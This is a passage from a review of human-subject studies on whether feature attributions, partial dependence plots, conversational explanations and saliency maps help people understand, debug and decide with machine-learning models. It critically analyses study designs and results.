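| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

People in the bottom row often thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers in the data. The row above it is harder to interpret, because someone who writes "SHAP value" may not know what a SHAP value is, or may just be saving time in a 44-minute survey. Kaur and colleagues say they found it hard to separate a general understanding of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores. Still, about half of the participants gave wrong descriptions.

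The manipulated charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model no less ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness above neutral. Few mentioned any suspicion about the data, the model or the tools.

Some participants invented reasons for what the charts showed. One approved of a chart in which widowed people were more likely to have high incomes, reasoning that they inherit assets. Another, with four years of experience, noticed no problems in the manipulated charts. But a participant with only two months of experience was worried by the spike in the late thirties.

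This is good evidence that people trusted the model too much, but weaker evidence that the charts caused this. Some participants based their rating on the accuracy figures and their own past experience, and the study had no comparison group without charts.

The additive model's charts were easier to use than SHAP's. People who had them correctly answered more of the factual questions, such as which feature was third most important, and reported less mental effort. The models also differed, so the advantage may not come only from the design of the charts.

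### Ready-made charts and quick answers

In a later experiment with a control group, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 119 machine-learning practitioners into five groups. Two groups had static charts, either from an additive model or from SHAP. Two had interactive dashboards, either the What-If Tool or Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard. The control group had a model and a notebook but no ready-made explanations.

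The researchers expected static charts to encourage satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of weighing all the information. They hoped interactive tools would make people think harder. This hope had some support. According to Kaur and colleagues' 2020 summary, Hohman and colleagues' study of Gamut had found that interactivity was important to data scientists' understanding and satisfaction.

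Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the census data and the model, including which age range was most likely to have a high income and what change would reverse a prediction.

| Group | Minutes spent | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Additive-model charts | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
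| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

All four groups with tools did worse than the control group, by about 17 percentage points on average. The dashboards were no better than the static charts and took more effort. Some users complained about the number of colours, words and switches, and found the dashboards stressful to navigate.

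However, the control group also had access to explanations. Its hints included code for computing feature importance and partial dependence values, and a link to a tool that explains single predictions. For the question about the model's prediction for one person, the hint was the same kind of chart that the other groups saw. The experiment therefore mostly compares people who received finished charts with people who had to produce explanations themselves. That may be why the control group did better. More of its members read documentation and wrote their own code, and they were less confident in their answers.

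The other groups scored low enough to raise the question of whether participants were guessing. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so a person clicking at random would average 40 percent. Kaur and colleagues point out that people with tools chose answers that merely looked plausible about 60 percent of the time. But three of the five options were designed to look plausible, so random clicking would also give 60 percent. The short times and low effort in the groups with static charts fit satisficing, but they would also fit participants who barely tried.

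Recruitment may have contributed to this. The researchers advertised partly on Reddit, Twitter and Discord, and relied on people's own ratings of their experience. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) recruited their first participants on Reddit and LinkedIn and later excluded them. Interviews showed that most knew much less than their test scores suggested, and that they were using generative AI during the study. If the 2024 experiment had similar participants, random assignment should have spread them across all five groups, so they wouldn't easily explain why the control group did better. But the results would be a poor guide to how real practitioners use the tools.

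### Experience and caution

Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The participants had SHAP charts and could write their own code. They thought aloud as they worked and then answered ten questions.

The experts started with hypotheses about the data and used SHAP to check them. They looked closely at one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. The novices studied the charts in detail, went back to them before answering and based their explanation of the model on them. This also made them quick to believe what they thought they saw. One novice concluded from a chart that men were more likely to survive, while another concluded the opposite.

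The novices got 80.9 percent of the questions right and the experts 74.2 percent. With so few people, the difference has a standard error of about seven points, so it may well be chance, but there is no evidence here that expertise made people better at reading the charts. Both groups were very confident, at about 6 out of 7.

Several experts noticed suspicious patterns that came from the data or the model, but blamed SHAP for them and used it less. Only two experts recognised that the charts had revealed a real problem. An engineer who wrongly blames SHAP keeps using a faulty model.

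The larger studies differ on how much experience helps. In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to approve the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience did not predict satisficing, although it slightly reduced the number of wrong answers that came from a quick glance at the charts.

The two studies also differ on how confidence relates to accuracy. In the 2020 study, people who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). In the 2024 study, people who were more confident in their answers tended to score lower (correlation −0.25). The tasks may explain the difference. The 2020 questions mostly asked people to read facts off a chart, and people may know whether they can do that. The 2024 questions asked them to draw conclusions about the model, and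 a wrong conclusion could feel as convincing as a right one.

### Partial dependence plots in particular

These studies provide little evidence on whether users read partial dependence plots correctly. The one-feature charts in the 2020 study were the curves of an additive model and SHAP dependence plots, which show a feature's contribution to each case's prediction. The 2024 experiment included one question about partial dependence, but its results combine all five questions.

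In a study by Naqvi and colleagues, one expert called the plots the most helpful of all the charts, but novices found them "cluttered", "hazy" and "noisy". Novices tended to misread the more complex charts at first, though they improved during the session. The experts wanted to know how the software had calculated the values.

Abarca and colleagues tested the explanations they had added to DashAI, the program for people who don't write code. Their 20 participants, half of them novices, watched a demonstration video and then worked with three kinds of explanation:

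- partial dependence plots
- permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one feature's values
- SHAP explanations of single predictions

The only performance measure was whether people completed the tasks, which meant displaying the explanation and interpreting it aloud. The success rate was 90 percent for partial dependence, 100 percent for permutation importance and 80 percent for SHAP. The published criteria don't require the interpretation to be correct, so these figures show that people could operate the software but don't show whether they understood the plots.

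The study's other outcomes are ratings. Participants agreed that the explanations were useful and showed how accurate the model was, although none of the three explanations measures accuracy. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, who wanted more detail. Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that the model was predictable, but the ratings can't show an improvement because nobody used the program without explanations.

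None of these studies compares people who see a partial dependence plot with similar people who see the same model without one, so they can't show whether the plot itself helps anyone predict the model's output, find its faults or make better decisions.

### Feeling that one understands

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature attributions make people overrate their understanding. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people often believe they know how a familiar device works until someone asks them to explain it.

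The participants played private lenders on a loan website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's predicted risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red cells marked values that, according to SHAP, raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. Participants could also load other requests, or enter an invented one and see the model's prediction for it.

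Forty people took part in video calls with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part on their own. At each stage they rated how well they understood the model, from 1 to 7.

| Stage | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of predicting the model | 4.10 | 4.63 |
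| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the crowd workers' ratings, but the test results then lowered them to well below their starting level. Having to explain the model in writing was enough to lower the moderated group's ratings. The crowd workers, who spent less than half as long exploring the explanations, hardly lowered their ratings until they saw their test results.

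The test had eight questions. Six asked for the range in which a predicted risk would fall, and two asked people to pick the riskiest or safest of three requests. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66. Both groups had learned something about the model, but much less than they thought.

This result doesn't measure how much participants learned from the explanations. Everyone saw both predictions and explanations before the test, and predictions alone might have led to the same scores. Some of the final drop may also reflect disappointment at doing poorly on a hard test. But a designer who had stopped after the second stage would have reported that the explanations improved understanding, which is a good reason not to rely on a single rating.

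Recordings of six participants thinking aloud suggest that the errors came from turning patterns in some requests into general rules. The participants found these patterns by looking for unusual colours and comparing pairs of requests. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, without noticing that other features such as gender mattered too. SHAP had assigned numbers to the features of each request, and the participants had trouble telling which patterns would hold for other requests.

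### Dashboards, conversations and bad advice

A dashboard with several kinds of explanation might give people a more complete understanding. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications, before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time.

The control group saw the advice without explanations. The dashboard group could also open a partial dependence plot, SHAP attributions, a decision path, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for editing the application. Three more groups got the same explanations through a chat. The first chose questions with buttons. The second did too, but was also asked to compare the explanations with the features they had relied on themselves. The third typed questions, which GPT-4 answered.

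| | Advice only | Dashboard | Basic chat | Chat with comparisons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. All four groups with explanations kept significantly fewer of their own correct answers than the control group. Only the basic chat significantly increased switching to correct advice. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70 percent people would have achieved by always following the AI.

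The tests in the experiment by He and colleagues don't support the abstract's claim that conversation gave people a better understanding than the dashboard. The groups' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly. When people chose the three features they considered most important, the GPT-4 group's choices matched SHAP's ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations, even though the GPT-4 group spent the most time on the study, 62 minutes on average compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

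He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth here too. People who felt they understood the system relied on it more when it was wrong, which fits this idea. But people could also rely on a system more because its many charts and fluent answers make it look more competent. In either case, a lender would be wrong to treat growing agreement with the AI as evidence that its loan officers understand it better.

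### When clearer charts lower trust

If a loan model discriminates against some applicants, a good explanation should make people trust it less. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found this effect across a series of studies with 818 people who were not machine-learning experts. They compared six charts that explain single predictions, including LIME and SHAP charts and ceteris-paribus profiles (single ICE curves).

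The researchers measured comprehension by asking people to work out what the model would decide, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards each decision. Charts that people understood better made them trust biased models less, mainly because they noticed more bias. Experiments that changed the charts' design confirmed that this relationship was causal. For example, printing the size of each feature's contribution helped people understand the model and detect its bias.

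This loss of trust is a good result for an applicant or a regulator, because the chart has exposed a real reason to distrust the model. A company that judges its explanations by customers' trust would count it as a failure and might choose a more confusing chart. Trust increased when the researchers made the model fairer, so people were not just reacting against clear charts.

However, trust also increased when Kaufman and colleagues changed a chart to make the bias less noticeable, without changing the model. People still understood the model's decisions almost as well. A lender could therefore regain its customers' trust by redesigning the chart while still rejecting the same applicants.

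## Whether saliency maps help people predict and debug a model

People who use saliency maps to understand an image classifier see which pixels mattered in a few pictures and have to work out what the network will do with the next one. The players in Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment faced the same difficulty. Researchers test this ability by asking people to predict a network's output or find a fault in it.

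### Predicting the output

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results: six animals it had found, three it had missed and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each example, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to make a prediction about.

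People with maps got 60.7 percent right, and people without them got 55.1 percent. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounted to less than one photograph in 14. Both groups did worse than if they had answered "yes" every time, which would have scored 71 percent because the test included no photographs in which the network had correctly found no animal.

Participants expected the network to be right 67 percent of the time, but it was right on only 43 percent of these photographs. Across all groups, their predictions were correct for 79 percent of the animals the network found, 47 percent of its false alarms and 37 percent of the animals it missed. The maps helped little with the misses, because a map for a missed animal usually highlights almost nothing.

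The maps did change what people noticed. Parts of the animal, such as legs, tail and outline, made up 84 percent of the features that participants with maps thought the network was using, compared with 55 percent for participants without maps. Those without maps mentioned background and colour more often. A map can't mark the brightness or contrast of a whole picture, so Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may lead people to neglect such properties even when the network depends on them. A map of one horse also doesn't show how far the score would fall in another photograph if the legs were hidden.

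*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) describes two experiments in which saliency maps made people worse at predicting a network's mistakes. Crowd workers saw photographs that the network had misclassified, each with its true label, and tried to pick the network's wrong answer from five labels, four of them chosen at random. One group also saw five maps of each photograph, made with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and three settings of a perturbation method.

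In the first experiment, workers with maps picked the right label 73 percent of the time and workers without maps 81 percent, but the two groups saw different photographs and most workers were in both groups. The second experiment showed both groups the same 200 photographs and put each worker in only one group. Workers with maps scored 63 percent and workers without maps 73 percent.

Most of the loss came from photographs in which the network had confused two similar-looking things. For these, the maps lowered accuracy from 84 to 66 percent. They also lowered accuracy when the surroundings had probably caused the error, as when the network labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain. When the network seemed to have used only part of an object, or the wrong object, scores were slightly higher with maps, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

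The task was probably too easy without maps to test fairly whether they help. When the alternatives are random, the label that looks most like the picture is usually the network's answer, and five unfamiliar maps may just have made workers doubt that label. The experiments show that maps can distract people from good evidence they already have, but because workers saw all five maps together, we can't tell which of them made workers do worse.

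### Where the model looked and what it saw there

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that the same kinds of map could help a lot with one classifier and not at all with another. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers and analysed data from about 240 in each of three experiments. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The new photographs came without maps, so participants could not read the answer off a map.

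One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps that mark visually striking areas of a photograph without using the network at all, which tests whether any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues scored each method by its utility:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who trained with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who trained without maps}}$$

A utility of 1 means that the maps made no difference. Bold type marks the methods that were significantly better than no maps.

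| Maps seen in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky and wolf classifier was biased because it had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. In the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84 percent of its answers, compared with 63 percent for people without maps. The leaves came from two plant families that differ in details such as veins and edges but not in overall shape, and most people without training can't tell them apart. Maps also improved people's predictions for the leaves,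 but by less. The foxes were kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused, and no method improved people's predictions for them.

Colin and colleagues say the pattern arises because a saliency map shows where the evidence was, but not how the network used it. If a map is bright on the snow, a viewer can state the rule ("snow means wolf") and check the next photograph for snow. If the maps of both foxes are bright on the ears, the viewer has no such rule, because both animals have ears.

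To test this idea, they compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using a program that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the maps were, and the foxes' regions looked very alike. The complexity of the maps did not explain why they failed for the foxes.

This explanation is convincing but rests on only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. The researchers chose the foxes because the network got so many of them wrong. Its errors on the huskies followed a simple rule about the background, but its errors on the foxes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, even with a better explanation.

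### Finding faults

The husky experiment suggests that maps could help with debugging, since a classifier's reliance on snow is a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested which faults show up in maps, and then whether people notice them.

They introduced four kinds of fault. To create a misleading background, they pasted every bird in the training pictures onto the same kind of sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97 percent of empty backgrounds as if the animals were there. To create labelling errors, they swapped the labels of 10 percent of the training pictures. They also reset some of a trained network's parameters to random values, and gave networks kinds of pictures that were not in their training data.

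| Fault | What the maps looked like |
|---|---|
| Misleading background | Bright on the background, as they should be |
| Wrong training labels | Much the same as maps from a network trained with the correct labels |
| Reset parameters | Unchanged for several methods when only the higher layers were reset |
| Unfamiliar pictures | Often similar to maps from a network trained on such pictures |

The result for reset parameters is the randomisation failure of guided backpropagation and similar methods. With unfamiliar pictures, many maps of a piece of clothing looked alike whether the network had learned clothing or handwritten digits, but the two networks usually ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders. Someone looking at the maps could easily have missed this difference, although a computer could have detected it.

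In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's predictions, and maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the model. They clearly rejected the models with wrong training labels, a reset top layer or unfamiliar breeds. They gave the predictions rather than the maps as their main reason, since anyone who knows dogs can see that a poodle labelled "beagle" is a mistake.

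Maps should help most when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Most testers of the model with the misleading background noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but their ratings varied widely, with medians of 2 or 3, and some still recommended the model. All participants had maps, so the study doesn't show whether the maps made them more suspicious than the predictions alone would have. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely on maps more in an unfamiliar field, where they couldn't spot a wrong label.

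### Faults that nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in the background experiment, a hospital engineer usually doesn't know where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who doesn't know that the model they received detects knee arthritis by a hospital's tag on the X-ray.

They built such models by adding a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model faulty if more than 85 percent of the pictures switched to the cue's class, and normal if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10 percent did.

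If the engineer already suspects the tag and makes maps of X-rays that carry it, the maps will usually highlight it. On X-rays of children's hands, the maps' similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale where unrelated pictures score close to 0. Maps were much worse at showing reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Blur has no outline to highlight, and a bright background could mean many things.

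If the engineer looks only at X-rays without a tag, the maps can't highlight one. Maps from the faulty and normal models did differ on these X-rays. For three of the four methods, their similarity was below 0.4, which Adebayo and colleagues regard as weak. But to notice this difference, the engineer would need a normal model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Even if an explanation contains evidence of a cue, a person still has to notice that evidence.

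The maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers added the tag to X-rays and ran the *normal* models, which ignored it, the maps still resembled the ideal tag map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61 for the hands. An engineer looking for tags could reject a sound model. Guided backpropagation was the best method at highlighting a tag the model used, but also the most prone to highlighting one it ignored, probably because it redraws sharp outlines whether or not they affect the predicted class.

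In a user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers warned roughly half of the participants that the models might rely on misleading cues. Some participants saw only the models' predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps or another kind of explanation. The median rating of the faulty models was 4 among participants who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned.

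So the maps seem to have made people less enthusiastic, but not enough to reject a faulty model. Only one group did that, with a median of 2. They had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. TCAV results identify the cue by name, so users don't have to recognise it themselves as they do with a saliency map, but someone has to think of the cue before TCAV can test for it.

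Experienced people with more tools can do better. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), 18 machine-learning practitioners examined a classifier of bird species using an interface that offered saliency maps, text summaries of what the model used across many pictures, comparisons between classes and searches for particular concepts. Two-thirds of them identified bugs.

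Balayn and colleagues' interviews with practitioners, held before they built the interface, suggest why the other tools mattered. Practitioners would form a hypothesis from one picture, for example that the model recognised a gila woodpecker by the cactus it was sitting on, and then look for the same thing in other pictures. Some wanted a count instead, such as how many of the birds labelled "gila woodpecker" the model had recognised by a cactus. To get that count from saliency maps, somebody has to look at every map and name what it highlights.

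Some practitioners misinterpreted the explanations, and confirmation bias led them to report the wrong bugs. All 18 had the full interface, so the study doesn't show how many bugs they would have found without maps, or without any explanations. It does suggest that maps can be one useful source of hypotheses if the user can check them.

### A map that contains the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested how much people could gain from better saliency maps by creating an "oracle" map that reveals the answer.

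Their participants, who had some experience with machine learning, did two tasks with models meant to detect trains and buses. In one task, they chose which of two models was more likely to be right. The researchers had trained one model properly and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as trains and buses. In the other, participants predicted whether the properly trained model would change its answer if someone blurred a large rectangle in the picture. They studied 32 examples before each task.

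The researchers wrote simple rules for the oracle by hand. In the choice between models, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if a model detected a train or bus, and some other object if the model didn't. If both models gave the same answer, the map of the more confident one was brighter. The difference between the two maps therefore always indicated the right choice for a picture. In the blurring task, the oracle highlighted a vehicle when the model detected one and scattered its highlights at random when the model didn't, to convey that blurring would change nothing.

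| Maps | Chose the better model | Predicted the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 57% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80% | 65% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 69% | 63% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 49% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 67% | 58% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 76% | 68% |

No difference from the group without maps was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence that maps are useless. Each group had only about six people and the margins of error were around ten points, so a real gain of eight points could easily have gone undetected.

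The score of the group that had the oracle throughout is more informative. They got only 76 percent right overall, although anyone who had worked out the oracle's rules could have correctly answered every question about a single picture in the first task. Their descriptions of the models varied widely. One participant decided that a model "tends to use things that have smooth lines".

Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but when people had to choose between models, only the oracle had this effect. In that task, 42 percent of people with the oracle mentioned that one model mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 17 percent without maps and 13 percent with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The people with the oracle still didn't choose significantly better.

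In the blurring task, the maps seem to have made descriptions worse. The simplest pattern was that if the model detected no vehicle in a picture, it still detected none after blurring. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, but only 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 4 of the 12 with the oracle did. The difference between the first two groups is unlikely to be chance, even with so few people. The maps may have drawn attention to single pictures and away from the list of results, where the pattern was easy to see. People who had maps only for the examples often compared a new picture with similar ones, while those who had maps throughout rarely did.

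Better maps can still help in some cases. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, trained networks to keep their maps faithful when images are altered, and users performed better with the corrected maps. But the oracle experiment suggests that inaccuracy isn't the only problem with maps, because its participants had the right information and didn't know how to read it. A short explanation of what the highlights meant might have helped them more than improving the highlights.

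### Misreading highlighted words

Readers can misjudge how much each word in a text mattered to a model, even when a saliency map shows it directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 review sentences, with each word shaded in a random strength of red. They asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. Because the shading was random, the researchers could separate its effect on the ratings from that of the words themselves.

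The shading had by far the largest effect on the answers, so people did broadly understand the maps. But other things mattered too:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters, probably because they cover a larger coloured area.
- Words in long sentences seemed less important.
- Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than neutral ones with the same shading.
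- Ratings crept upwards as people worked through the sentences.

Some participants replaced the model's judgement with their own. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter. This is a serious problem for debugging, since an engineer would want to discover that a model relies on punctuation.

The effects of word length, sentence length and time appeared again when 25 German speakers rated sentences for a fact-checking system. Word length also mattered in a third study, which used real attributions from integrated gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) shows that the surrounding words also have an effect.

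In the third study, Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bars of equal width above the words, and the effect of word length disappeared. Adjusting the colours to cancel the predicted errors removed the upward drift in ratings but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other influences remained with both remedies. Designers can correct for the size of a coloured box more easily than for readers' beliefs about punctuation.

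### Whether metrics predict usefulness

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers would like to choose saliency maps by automatic metrics, such as deletion tests. Across the methods and classifiers they tested, Colin and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between how well a method scored on deletion and how much it helped people predict the model. Methods with better scores may even have tended to help less, and some of those with the best scores were among the least useful to people.

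Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in an experiment with 166 people, mostly graduates in computing. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class, each with its saliency map. They estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly, then judged which of six further photographs it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
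|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about further photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method was best (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than users of LIME or guided backpropagation. They also made significantly fewer wrong judgements than LIME users, but their lead over guided backpropagation users on this measure could be due to chance. The three groups reported about the same trust in the network and the maps, and about the same satisfaction with the explanations. A company that asked users only for their opinions would have missed the differences in performance. The study had no group without maps, so even Grad-CAM users may have done no better than they would have with the photographs alone.

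Kares and colleagues also tested whether, within each method, people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored well. Of the 21 combinations of method and metric, 12 showed a significant relationship, and in seven of those, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people made better estimates with Grad-CAM and LIME maps that changed more when the input changed slightly, although developers usually consider such maps unreliable. But better deletion scores did go with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, as did a larger share of highlighting on the labelled object for guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

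These relationships are too uncertain to guide a choice of metric. They come from only 12 classes, which differ in many ways besides their maps. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, and this omission probably makes the relationships look more reliable than they are.

A developer who picked the method that did best on the most metrics would have chosen guided backpropagation. In this experiment, that choice would have made users' estimates of accuracy only about two percentage points worse. It could do much more harm when a user wants to know why the network chose one class over another, because guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for both, and none of the seven metrics measures that.

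## Whether saliency maps improve people's decisions

A person can know which pixels a classifier used and still not know whether its answer is right. A saliency map could help a doctor make the right diagnosis from a scan by drawing attention to something the doctor had overlooked, such as a tiny bleed at the edge of a retina. It could also show that the model relied on something irrelevant, so that the doctor rejects its answer. If saliency maps help in either way, people who see them should make more accurate decisions than people who see only the model's predictions.

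### Guessing ages with good and bad maps

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a randomised trial in which 1,058 crowd workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Humans and neural networks are both fairly good at this, but they often disagree, so there is room for one to help the other. Some participants guessed without help and some saw a network's prediction. Others saw the prediction with one of three kinds of map:

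- Good maps, made with integrated gradients, came from the network that made the prediction. They mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face.
- Misleading maps came from a second network. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose backgrounds were brighter the older the person was, so its maps often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- Random maps showed blobs near the edge of the picture and had nothing to do with any network.

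The predictions always came from the same good network, so these three groups differed only in their maps.

| | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| People without help | 10.0 |
| The network alone | 8.5 |
| People with the prediction | 8.4 |
| People with the prediction and a good map | 8.0 |
| People with the prediction and a misleading map | 8.5 |
| People with the prediction and a random map | 8.7 |

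The prediction improved people's guesses by about a year and a half. None of the maps made a significant difference beyond that. The trial had a 93 percent chance of detecting a one-year difference between two groups, so a large benefit is unlikely, but good maps might still improve guesses by a few months. Another group saw no maps, but the researchers introduced the network as a teammate called Pat who "isn't perfect". That group's average error was also 8.0 years.

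Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's predictions. Neither the misleading nor the random maps significantly reduced it. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the good maps. One participant noticed that the network had done "a poor job recognizing face or features", but went along with its predictions because the ages sounded mostly correct.

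That participant had a point, since the predictions were good and people who ignored them because of a strange map would probably have guessed worse. But trust also didn't fall significantly on the photographs where the prediction was inaccurate and a warning would have been useful. People don't seem to treat an absurd map as a reason to doubt a prediction.

### Deciding whether to accept a label

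Many users only have to decide whether a model's answer is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested 320 people on this task, using a network that labels photographs. Every participant saw the photograph, the network's label and confidence score, and a short definition and three typical pictures of the class. Some also saw a saliency map. Others saw the three training pictures with the same label that were most similar to the photograph.

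The maps came from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that gives the class the highest score. For comparison, one group saw maps from a program that marks the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

| Shown in addition to the label | Correct on everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 72.4% | 61.7% |
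| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and a map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown Grad-CAM maps did no better than people who saw only the score. People shown similar pictures did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM maps or the maps made without the classifier. On dog breeds, people shown extremal perturbation maps or similar pictures did significantly worse than those who saw only the score. People shown Grad-CAM maps did slightly worse, but that difference could be due to chance.

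These results depend on how often the network was wrong. It mislabeled two-thirds of the photographs, because the researchers used equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, misclassified ones, and ones they had subtly altered to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown explanations tended to accept more labels, except those shown maps made without the classifier.

Suppose an explanation raises the acceptance rate by $a$ percentage points for right and wrong labels alike, and the network is right in a share $p$ of cases. The person's accuracy then changes by

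$$p\,a - (1-p)\,a = (2p-1)\,a$$

If $a$ is 5, accuracy rises by 3 points when the network is right 80 percent of the time and falls by 1.7 points when it is right only a third of the time. The explanation would look helpful in the first experiment and harmful in the second, although it didn't help anyone tell right labels from wrong ones in either.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on ordinary photographs, by leaving out the altered ones and weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in the data set. On ImageNet, people with only the confidence score got 84.8 percent right, and people with heatmaps got up to 88.8 percent. A program that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 55 percent would have got 80.8 percent.

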